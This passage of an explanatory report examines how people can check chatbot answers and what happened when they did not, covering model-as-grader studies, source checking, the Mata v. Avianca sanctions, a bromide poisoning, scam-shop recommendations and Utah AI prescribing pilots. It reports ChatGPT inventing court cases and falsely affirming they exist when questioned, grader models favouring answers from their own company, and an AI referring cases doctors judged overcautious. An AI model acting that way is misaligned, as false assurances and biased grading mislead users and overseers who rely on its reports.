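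independent votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

The nine models count as about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72% for the majority answer over all questions. Kohli's counts imply that unanimity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.9, about as much as agreement from one independent model that is right 80% of the time. Unanimity was useful evidence, but it occurred on only about a third of the questions.

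A majority vote can be worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of its questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user could not have known which one to believe. Chen points out that a vote cannot succeed when every model is wrong, and neither can a debate that ends in one of the models' own answers. On Chen's mixed set, all 15 models failed on the same 3.3% of the questions.

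For a newcomer, disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement. If two equally accurate models disagree about a yes-or-no question, each has a 50% chance of being right, which is a clear reason to look elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. They could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while web search did not predict accuracy. But participants chose their own sources, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of people who chose each source.

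### Asking a model to mark the answer

Another option is to show an answer to a model and ask whether it is correct. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, needed such a check because they were testing models on 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They first tested possible checks on very hard exam questions whose correct answers were known. Only 13% of the answers being checked were right. The percentages in the middle columns and the ratios are calculated from the published results.

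| Who marked the answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked simply | 91% | 89% | 1.0 | 13% |
| o3, asked simply | 78% | 45% | 1.8 | 21% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated checks | 25% | 6% | 4.5 | 40% |

Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether an answer was right didn't help, because it approved nearly everything. The strictest method accepted an answer only if two models both approved it after being asked repeatedly whether it fitted the question, whether it contained factual or logical errors, and whether it was correct. This did separate right answers from wrong ones, but it also rejected three-quarters of the right ones.

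Nie and colleagues then used a similar set of repeated checks, with o3 alone, on answers to the unsolved questions. Of the 144 answers that passed, people were able to review 91 and found only 10 correct. A common fault was citing references that did not exist, which the automatic check had missed.

A model's approval can still be useful evidence despite this poor result. Almost all the answers to these questions were wrong to begin with, so even a good check would approve more wrong answers than right ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, a check with a ratio of 4.5 would raise the chance that an approved answer is right to about 95%. But the ratio might be different for a question about a lease, and few users would run a dozen checks. Claude's results show that a simple request for approval can be much less informative.

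The model that marks an answer should come from a different company than the model that wrote it. Nie and colleagues found that, with simple prompts, models rated their own answers and those of other models from the same company too highly. More elaborate checks with o3 largely removed this bias.

### Testing the model on nearby questions

A user can also ask the model a similar question whose answer is easy to look up. This gives the user some idea of how often the model is right about the subject, which published test scores do not show, but it does not test the answer to the original question.

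*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* tests this on eight sports leagues, from the American National Football League to Finnish women's basketball. The main question was how many hours of play a league had in one season, which took some searching and arithmetic to answer. The easy question was the winning team's score in the final, which the models had to answer without searching the web. The three leagues with the fewest search results accounted for 80% of the cases where a model declined to answer an easy question that its training should have covered. In the first tests, Gemini 3 Flash also answered the main question least accurately for these leagues.

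The engineer suggests not relying on a model for a subject if it cannot answer the easy question. If it can, the engineer recommends turning on web search, asking the main question several times in new chats and seeing how much the answers vary. Across four models, answers that varied less were usually closer to the truth. The models' stated confidence did not help identify accurate answers, and one answer given with 90% confidence was almost 30% off.

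The engineer calls this work exploratory, and it used only one kind of main question. There were also exceptions. One model did badly on the easy question about the NFL, the league with the most coverage. Some models repeatedly overestimated the number of games in a little-known league, so their answers were consistent but wrong.

A wrong answer to a related question is probably more informative than a right one. Magnus' chatbot answered well about a familiar topic in philosophy, then made things up about a closely related but obscure one. So the test question should be at least as obscure as the real one. Before asking about a rarely prescribed drug, for example, a user could ask what strengths the tablets come in and compare the answer with the leaflet in the box.

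### Opening the sources

A source is more independent than a second model's answer because the model did not write it. But it helps only if it exists, supports the answer and applies to the user's case. Someone has to open the references to check this, because a list of them is not evidence of any of it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeing the source helps. They gave 162 people answers about three news articles on conservation research, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a model's explanation of the answer. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and the false trust, are estimates from the published averages.

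| What people could see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 11% | 46 seconds |
| Three matching paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 9% | 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 21% | 25 seconds |

When people had the article or the paragraphs, they accepted right answers about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In the experiments with exam problems and legal and medical questions, where they were given no source, the gap was at most about 20 points. The model's explanation saved time but led people to accept more than half of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, but it sometimes produced reasons against a wrong one.

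Real sources are harder to use than the articles in this experiment, which were short, written for the public, and contained the right answer by design. A newcomer who opens a court judgment may find the quoted sentence and still not know that a later case overruled it. Some of the wrong answers in the experiment were also easy to spot, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Canada. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people did best with the full text, since a few paragraphs can leave out something important.

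People also have to decide to verify an answer. In the Penn State experiment that McVerry describes, a health chatbot gave 477 people false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* compared four versions of the chatbot, which had either no way to verify the claim, a small warning icon, an optional verification button or a button that people had to click. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half clicked when it was optional. The experiment shows that verification can reduce misplaced trust, but because all the information was false, it cannot show whether people would keep their trust in true answers.

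Yazan and colleagues found that whether people checked an answer depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some people checked everything and others checked nothing, so neither group focused on the answers most likely to be wrong.

Searching can also mislead. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, searching online made people 18–22% more likely to believe false or misleading news articles. People with less digital skill were especially likely to find unreliable pages. For questions about medicines or the law, going straight to an official leaflet or a government website is safer than searching for the chatbot's claim using the chatbot's wording.

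The model can also do the searching. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested a revision method called Reflexion with and without outside tools such as web search, mostly on older models. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points without tools and rose by 7 with them. On school arithmetic, it fell by 19 points without tools and rose by 3 with them. However, another method, Self-Refine, raised accuracy on the document questions by 5 points without tools, so the way a model revises its answer also matters. Asking the model to "search for an official source and correct your answer if it disagrees" is therefore better than asking "Are you sure?", but the user still needs to open the source.

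### Asking a human expert

An expert can recognise a well-written false statement, and also knows which facts about the user's case matter. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together may not mention a kidney condition, but a pharmacist may ask about it. A second model given the same incomplete question may give the same inadequate answer, so agreement between models does not rule out this kind of error.

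Experts make mistakes too, and their knowledge covers a limited field. An expert's agreement is weaker evidence if it isn't independent. A lawyer who puts the question to the same chatbot adds little unless they check what it says. Recchia and colleagues found that people who see a model's answer first tend to move towards it. Experts may do the same. A user can reduce this risk by asking the expert the question before mentioning the chatbot's answer.

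The main drawbacks of asking an expert are cost and delay. The chatbot can reduce both by helping the user find the right kind of expert and ask a precise question. A pharmacist can often say within a few minutes whether two named drugs are safe together, but may need much longer to review a long chatbot conversation.

### Answers that a program can verify

In a few fields, a program can check an answer without relying on anyone's judgement. Nie and colleagues mention Lean, a proof assistant for mathematics, as an example of a more powerful check than asking models to assess an answer. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. Lean rejects any proof with a false step, however persuasive, so the check works even if the model is often wrong and the user can't understand the proof.

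The user then has to trust the checking program and make sure that the model proved the right statement. Trusting the program is usually the smaller worry, since the core of a proof assistant is a small program that many specialists have examined. Checking the statement is harder for a newcomer, because a theorem can be true but useless if its conditions are impossible to meet. For example, it is true that every tenant over 200 years old has paid the rent, but only because there are no such tenants. Lean would accept a proof of a theorem like this, and someone who cannot read the formal language might not notice the problem. An expert may therefore still have to read the statement, but this can take far less time than checking a long proof.

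Similar checks exist for everyday questions. A user can run a program a model wrote, although a few simple tests can miss serious faults, as the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment found. A spreadsheet can confirm that a loan repayment schedule adds up, but the user still has to take the interest rate and fees from the contract. No program can work out from rules alone whether two drugs are safe together, because that depends on evidence from patients.

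## What has happened when people acted on answers they had not checked?

Many people act on an answer without taking the time to open its sources or call a pharmacist. The consequences are hard to measure. Researchers can count how often people in an experiment choose the wrong course of action, but the participants aren't really ill. Court records describe real mistakes, but only those that a judge noticed and wrote about. A doctor's report on one patient can show that an answer contributed to an injury, but not how often this happens.

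### A trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,298 adults in the UK were each given one or two of ten medical scenarios and decided what to do as if they were at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

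The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group told to use whatever they normally would. Most people in the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
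|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | About the same as people using a model |

The control group's 48% is a calculated upper limit. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using a model. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that doctors call red flags.

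The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in how well they chose a course of action. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. In a summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results support this for identifying a condition. But injuries depend more directly on what people do, and the control group was no better at choosing what to do.

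When given the whole scenario, the models in the trial named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases. The transcripts show that they named one in only about 69 of 100 conversations with people, and at most about 34 of 100 final responses from those people included one. So in about 26 of 100 cases the model failed to name a relevant condition in conversation, and in at least 34 more it named one but the person's final response left it out.

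Many of the early losses probably came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users limited what the model could reply by asking narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be due to stress. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

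The later losses came when people chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. People listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final responses, and 39% of those were right. Choosing at random from the suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so people's judgement added little. This fits the laboratory studies in which people struggled to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions, which is more sensible.

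All three models are now old, and today's leading models know much more. But lack of knowledge explains little of the failure to name a condition, since the old models named one correctly 95% of the time when given the full scenario. A newer model would have to get the user to mention the missing symptoms, then make clear which possibility matters most. Better knowledge could help more with choosing a course of action, because the old models chose correctly only 56% of the time even with the full scenario. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether newer models' higher test scores will mean better results for users.

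They also found that common tests of medical chatbots did not predict how well people would do when using the chatbots. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. When the researchers replaced the participants with a second model playing the patient, 61% of these simulated patients named a relevant condition, nearly twice the rate for real people.

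The trial measured how often people make poor choices about written scenarios, not how often chatbot users come to harm. Participants received £2.25 and had no symptoms. A frightened patient might describe a headache more carefully or less clearly than they did. Most scenarios involved common conditions, and results could differ for rare ones.

### A poisoning from a salt substitute

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations, and his doctors found a very high blood level of bromide, which builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. He spent three weeks in hospital.

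After he improved, he told the doctors that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to cut chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

The doctors did not have his conversation, so they could not tell exactly what he had asked or been told. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The reply included a note that the answer depended on context, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer may have been reasonable for a chemistry question but dangerous for one about food.

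The case shows that a chatbot's answer can contribute to a serious injury, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT recommended eating bromide, and we can't tell from it how many people have had a similar experience.

### A lawyer asks whether his cases are real

The best-documented legal case is *Mata v. Avianca*, because the judge set out the lawyers' conduct step by step in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel.

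Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts. He knew how to look up a case, but he did not know this area of federal law, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

Schwartz told ChatGPT to "argue that" an airline's bankruptcy extends the time limit for suing it, without first asking whether it does. He then asked for cases supporting the argument, then for more. ChatGPT described court decisions that did not exist, with plausible names, judges and reference numbers.

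A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document because Schwartz could not practise in that court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not read any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of those cases. The court could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to supply copies. LoDuca and Schwartz then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up.

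A reader without legal training could have seen some of the faults in these excerpts. The invented decision in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, who had missed a flight because of overbooking. Castel called the decision's legal analysis "gibberish".

At some point, Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that the cases were available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It is uncertain from the court record whether Schwartz relied on these replies, although the exchange looks like a clear example of someone relying on a rethink prompt.

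Schwartz's screenshots of the exchange are undated, and he gave two accounts of when it took place. In May 2023, he told the court that ChatGPT had assured him its material was reliable, which suggested that he had asked before filing. In June, he said that he had asked only after the court threatened penalties. He said he already strongly suspected that the case was fake, and that the reply confirmed that ChatGPT answered without regard for the truth. Castel found the two accounts contradictory and treated them as evidence of bad faith. The record therefore shows that ChatGPT gave a false answer when Schwartz checked with it, but not that the answer reassured anyone.

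Asking ChatGPT whether the case was real was a poor check, no matter when he asked. ChatGPT had no court record to compare with its first answer, and its answer would presumably have been "yes" for a real case too. The reply also falsely listed two databases as containing the case. This made the claim sound more solid, but anyone with access to either database could easily have tested it by searching for the case.

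Schwartz had also made a much better check, independent of ChatGPT. He testified that he had looked for the full *Varghese* decision and could not find it. The judge could not tell whether he did so before the first filing or only before supplying the copies. The failed search was a sign that the case might not exist, but Schwartz said he had assumed the decision might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access, because he did not think ChatGPT could invent a case.

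Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He was punishing their failure to admit the problem promptly as well as the original mistake, and wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted it soon after Avianca's lawyers raised it.

### What the court records count

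Since 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that it contained 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026. Most involve people without lawyers, but Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

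*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) breaks down the American cases in the database as of 27 July 2026.

| Year | US cases | People without lawyers | Lawyers | Cases with a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 524 | 308 (59%) | 208 (40%) | 97 |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 405 (61%) | 256 (38%) | 58 |

Judges and expert witnesses account for most of the remaining cases. The share involving lawyers is striking because they are trained to look up citations and usually have the tools to do it.

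Langham describes a fast-growing problem, with 11 American cases in 2023 and 37 in 2024. But the worldwide figures Robert reports suggest that the number has peaked. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter by late November, though he may still find more from recent months. He credits the fall mainly to better models and tools, and he thinks the total is small, "all things considered".

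The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a study of 4.5 million civil lawsuits in US federal courts since 2005. People without lawyers brought about 11% of these suits for two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The study also found AI-generated text in about one in five recent complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit.

The courts received about 200,000 of these suits a year on average, so people without lawyers would bring about 35,000 a year at the 2025 rate. If one in five used AI to write the complaint, that makes about 7,000 AI-written complaints a year. Charlotin's database has 308 American cases from 2025 in which a person without a lawyer relied on invented material, or very roughly one for every 23 of those complaints. The true ratio could be quite different, because the database also covers state courts and documents filed later in a lawsuit.

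Even an exact ratio would understate how often people file invented material, because it would count only the cases where courts exposed it. Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. An allegation by the other side is not normally enough. The database misses a case if nobody looks up the citation or the judge ignores it without comment.

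Many of the people involved got only a warning. When American courts imposed fines, they most often set them between $1,000 and $5,000. In a Michigan case from January 2026, the court refused to consider a "Legal Analysis Report" that a woman without a lawyer had produced with ChatGPT, because it contained false citations and misstated the law. She also lost the motion, though she might have lost it anyway.

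People can also rely on an AI answer they did not ask for. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England cited a case that did not exist. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search.

### Shops that take the money

When a chatbot gives a shopper a wrong answer, someone may profit from it. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots about 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy a brand's products or which regional websites it has. The researchers then looked for websites that impersonated a real shop, used the name of a closed one or sold imitations.

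These risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky website, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included one, so about 6% of all its answers included a risky website without a warning.

The test measured what the chatbots displayed and did not follow any shoppers, so nobody knows how many would have visited these websites, paid and lost money. The figures also do not represent shopping questions in general, because some kinds, such as questions about regional websites, produced risky results more often than others. Small brands were affected most, probably because reliable information about them is scarcer online. Their customers are also less likely to know what the real website looks like.

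A language model invents a court case by accident, because of how it produces text, whereas someone builds a fake shop to deceive people. A chatbot can mistake the shop for a real one, just as a person can. If it found the shop's page by searching the web, its answer has a real source, so opening that source does not help a shopper who cannot recognise a fake. Asking a second chatbot may not help either, because it may find the same page.

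Losses from bad financial or tax advice are harder to trace, since a sensible investment can lose money too. A mistake on a tax return may surface years later, when the taxpayer no longer has a record of the conversation. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. The insurer has an interest in keeping that settlement closed.

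### From a wrong answer to harm

Four things recur in these cases: the question leaves out an important fact, the user accepts the answer, a worthless check reassures them, and nobody else catches the mistake in time. Few cases clearly include all four.

| Case | What the question left out | Why the user accepted the answer | False reassurance | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical trial | Symptoms, in about half of the first messages studied | Could not tell the good suggestions from the bad | None reported | Nobody, since participants decided alone |
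| Bromide poisoning | Possibly that the substitute was for food | Unknown | Unknown | Doctors, but only after he became ill |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Whether the argument was correct | The cases looked real | ChatGPT's claim that they existed, if Schwartz believed it | LoDuca, who did not read them, and Avianca's lawyers, who looked them up |
| Shopping test | Nothing important | No shoppers took part | Not tested | The shopper, or perhaps the bank |

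The false check is the least well documented of the four. Court decisions and medical reports rarely include the full conversation, so they seldom show whether the user asked the model to reconsider. *Mata v. Avianca* does include that question, but the lawyer gave conflicting accounts of how he understood the reply.

A wrong answer does harm only if it gets through every stage. Out of all the questions people ask,

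share that end in harm = share answered wrongly × share of those accepted × share of those nobody catches × share of those that do damage.

Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. The user accepts six of them, someone else catches three of those six, and acting on one of the other three causes harm. The error rate is 10%, but the rate of harm is 1%. If nobody else sees the answers, acting on two of the six causes harm, so the rate of harm doubles to 2% while the error rate stays at 10%.

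The chance that someone catches a mistake differs greatly between fields. In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and Avianca's lawyers found the invented cases within two weeks. A person who changes their diet or pays an online shop has no such opponent. Courts may therefore have the longest list of AI mistakes partly because they are good at catching them, so a shorter list in another field does not show that people there are safer.

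Involving more people also helps less than one might expect if each assumes that another has checked. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and Schwartz trusted ChatGPT. Neither lawyer had read any of the invented decisions in the document in full, because no full text existed.

### Harm that leaves a record and help that does not

Published cases make chatbots look more dangerous than they are, because successes usually go unreported. Nobody writes a case report when a chatbot correctly tells someone that a headache can wait until morning, and no court hears about it when a landlord returns a deposit to a tenant who used a chatbot for help. Law has a public list of failures, but Bloomberg Government found no database that tracks wins by people who represented themselves with the help of AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that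 the rise in lawsuits without lawyers may be partly good news, since AI may be helping people who could not have reached a court before.

Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 news story in which ChatGPT suggested the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to explain it. Journalists chose the story because it was remarkable, so it is no better than the bromide case as a guide to how often such outcomes occur.

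Much harm also goes unrecorded. A person who wrongly believes they have no legal claim never files one, and someone who loses a case because of a poor argument may blame the judge. An invented citation is easy to prove because the case either exists or doesn't, but other mistakes look like ordinary legal writing. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Looking up a citation would catch none of these errors, and they are much less likely to appear in Charlotin's database. AI's legal work may therefore have improved less than the fall in recorded cases during 2026 suggests.

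A randomised trial avoids this problem because it counts everyone who took part, whether or not anything went wrong. Unlike a list of chatbot failures, it also shows how people do without a chatbot. In the medical trial, most people in the control group chose the wrong course of action too.

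## When is it reasonable to act on an answer you cannot check?

Refusing to act on anything a chatbot says is not a safe policy, because doing nothing can also cause harm. A user needs to know how likely it must be that an answer is right before acting on it is better than doing nothing.

Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *G* the gain from acting if it is right, and *L* the loss from acting if it is wrong. Acting then gains, on average, *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is more than zero only if

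*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*).

The same rule exists in medicine as advice on when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although doctors have not widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm), which equals *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*).

Suppose a user is 89% sure of each of two answers, the confidence that GPT-4 Turbo's surviving answers justified on the causal questions. The first answer is that milk with a little lemon juice can replace buttermilk in pancakes. If it is right, the user can make breakfast, and if it is wrong, they waste the batter. The second is that someone whose blood pressure tablets make them dizzy can safely halve the dose. If it is right, the dizziness ends a few days before they could have seen a doctor, but if it is wrong, they risk a stroke. The gains and losses below are made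 up, with each gain set at 1.

| | Pancakes | Tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the answer is wrong | 1 | 50 |
| Confidence needed to act | 50% | 98% |
| Average result of acting at 89% | Gain of 0.78 | Loss of 4.61 |

If an answer has an 89% chance of being right, acting on it is worthwhile on average only if the loss from a wrong answer is less than about eight times the gain from a right one. The subject of the question doesn't determine whether the loss is that small, since even a change to a recipe can be dangerous if someone at the table has an allergy.

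The losses also depend on who bears them. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Someone who minds wasted batter twice as much as in the example needs to be 67% sure before acting, so two people can reasonably make different choices given the same answer.

The rule can also be used to decide when to ask a model to think again. On the causal questions, GPT-4 Turbo's first answer was right 70% of the time overall, 89% of the time when the model kept it after the rethink prompt, and 58% of the time when the model changed it. All three figures are above the 50% needed for the pancakes and below the 98% needed for the tablets, so the prompt could not change either decision. It could change a decision only if the loss was between about 1.4 and 8 times the gain.

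### When you can ask someone first

The simple rule compares acting with doing nothing, but a user can often call a pharmacist before deciding. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes three ranges for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests first between the two.

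The same calculation applies to a chatbot's answer. Suppose a check costs *c* in time, money or delay and always shows whether the answer is right. A user who checks first and acts only if the answer is right gains *pG* − *c* on average. Checking first is better than doing nothing if *p* is above *c* ÷ *G*, and better than acting at once if *p* is below 1 − *c* ÷ *L*.

Suppose checking uses up a fifth of the benefit of acting on a correct answer. For the pancakes, checking is then worthwhile only if the user is between 20% and 80% sure, so a user who is 89% sure should just cook. For the tablets, the range is 20% to 99.6%, so the same user should call the pharmacist. That range is somewhat narrower in practice because pharmacists can be wrong.

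Acting on a wrong answer does less harm if you can notice the mistake in time and undo the step. For example, someone can stop using a new skin cream when a rash appears. The man who ate sodium bromide could have stopped at any time during the three months, but he apparently did not know it was harming him.

Users are rarely sure of the probability itself. Suppose 89% is the average of two possibilities: the drug is common and the model is right 99% of the time, or the drug is rare and the model is right 79% of the time. The average is the figure to use for a single decision that has to be made now. But a user who can find out which kind of drug it is should do so first, because 99% is enough for the tablets and 79% is not.

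A newcomer may not know how serious the loss from a mistake would be either. If they ask the chatbot, the decision depends on two unchecked answers from the same model. It is safer to assume a serious loss unless they can rule one out by other means.

### What would the person do otherwise?

People who ask a chatbot about a rash may have no doctor to ask instead. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, argues for letting AI into medicine because of long waits, high prices and a shortage of workers. Medical Economics (2026) cites survey data putting the average wait for a new patient's appointment at about 26 days in major US cities. Choosing to wait that long with a treatable condition also has consequences.

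When a person has to act today, the size of the possible loss may not affect the decision. Suppose a tenant must send one of two forms before midnight, and either mistake would be equally bad. A coin toss would pick the right form 50% of the time, so a model that is right 60% of the time is worth following, however much is at stake.

Models now do better than most people on many questions. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, for example, the leading models score close to the maximum, far above skilled people from other fields who can search the web. But people seldom get the full benefit of this when they use a model. In the medical trial, models did far better when researchers gave them the full scenario than when people described it themselves, and the people using them chose no better course of action than the control group. It is therefore more reasonable to rely on a model for a question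 that contains all the relevant facts than for one about the user's own body or lease.

Companies with a financial interest also make the argument from access. Matt Pavelle co-founded Doctronic, whose AI has been renewing existing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. He told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. If that is right, even an imperfect renewal service could save lives. But about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported only anecdotes of benefit, because the office had scheduled most of its measurements of benefit for later.

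### The case against

Doctors' organisations worry most about errors that the patient cannot see. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh assessment, including a check for side effects and new drug interactions. A patient who feels well would not know that the assessment had missed something.

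The pilot's first five months give this worry a little support. Doctronic's own doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended and asked for more information about the other 9%. A second doctor usually thought the extra information was unnecessary, so at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The fair comparison would be how often two doctors disagree about renewals that a third doctor recommended, but the results do not include this.

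Another objection, from Marcoccia and colleagues, is that people nearly stop saying "I don't know" once a model offers them an answer. In effect, such people ignore the threshold and act as readily at 60% confidence as at 99%. But the advice in the researchers' film quiz was almost always wrong, so the quiz does not show how much this harms people when the advice is usually right. A system can also withhold judgment in some cases on its users' behalf. Doctronic's AI passed 28% of requests to a doctor instead of recommending a renewal, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. A general chatbot that answers nearly every question leaves users to decide when to withhold judgment.

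A model's mistake can also reach many people at once. Suppose 1,000 patients ask about the same pair of drugs. If each asks a different doctor, and 1% of doctors have the facts wrong, about ten patients will get bad advice. If they all ask one model that has a 1% chance of having the facts wrong and always gives the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that everybody does. The average number and each patient's risk are the same in both cases, so this is no reason for an individual patient to avoid the model, but it is a reason for a hospital or government to care more about a model's errors than about one doctor's. Using two models may not spread the risk as well as using two doctors, since models often give the same wrong answer. But a developer who finds the mistake can correct it for everybody.

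### Borrowing a track record

Unlike a newcomer, an institution can test a model on hundreds of cases. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults, based on a questionnaire and a face scan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how the company says doctors will review the prescriptions.

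| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

The published accounts differ. KSL reports that the second stage covers the next 500 or so patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the final sample as weekly, but the company and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* both describe it as monthly.

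To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement from the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The state also limits the AI to choosing among a few treatments applied to the skin, and requires it to turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or severely affected. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do greater harm that is harder to undo. It is applying the decision rule to a whole class of questions so that patients don't each have to apply it themselves.

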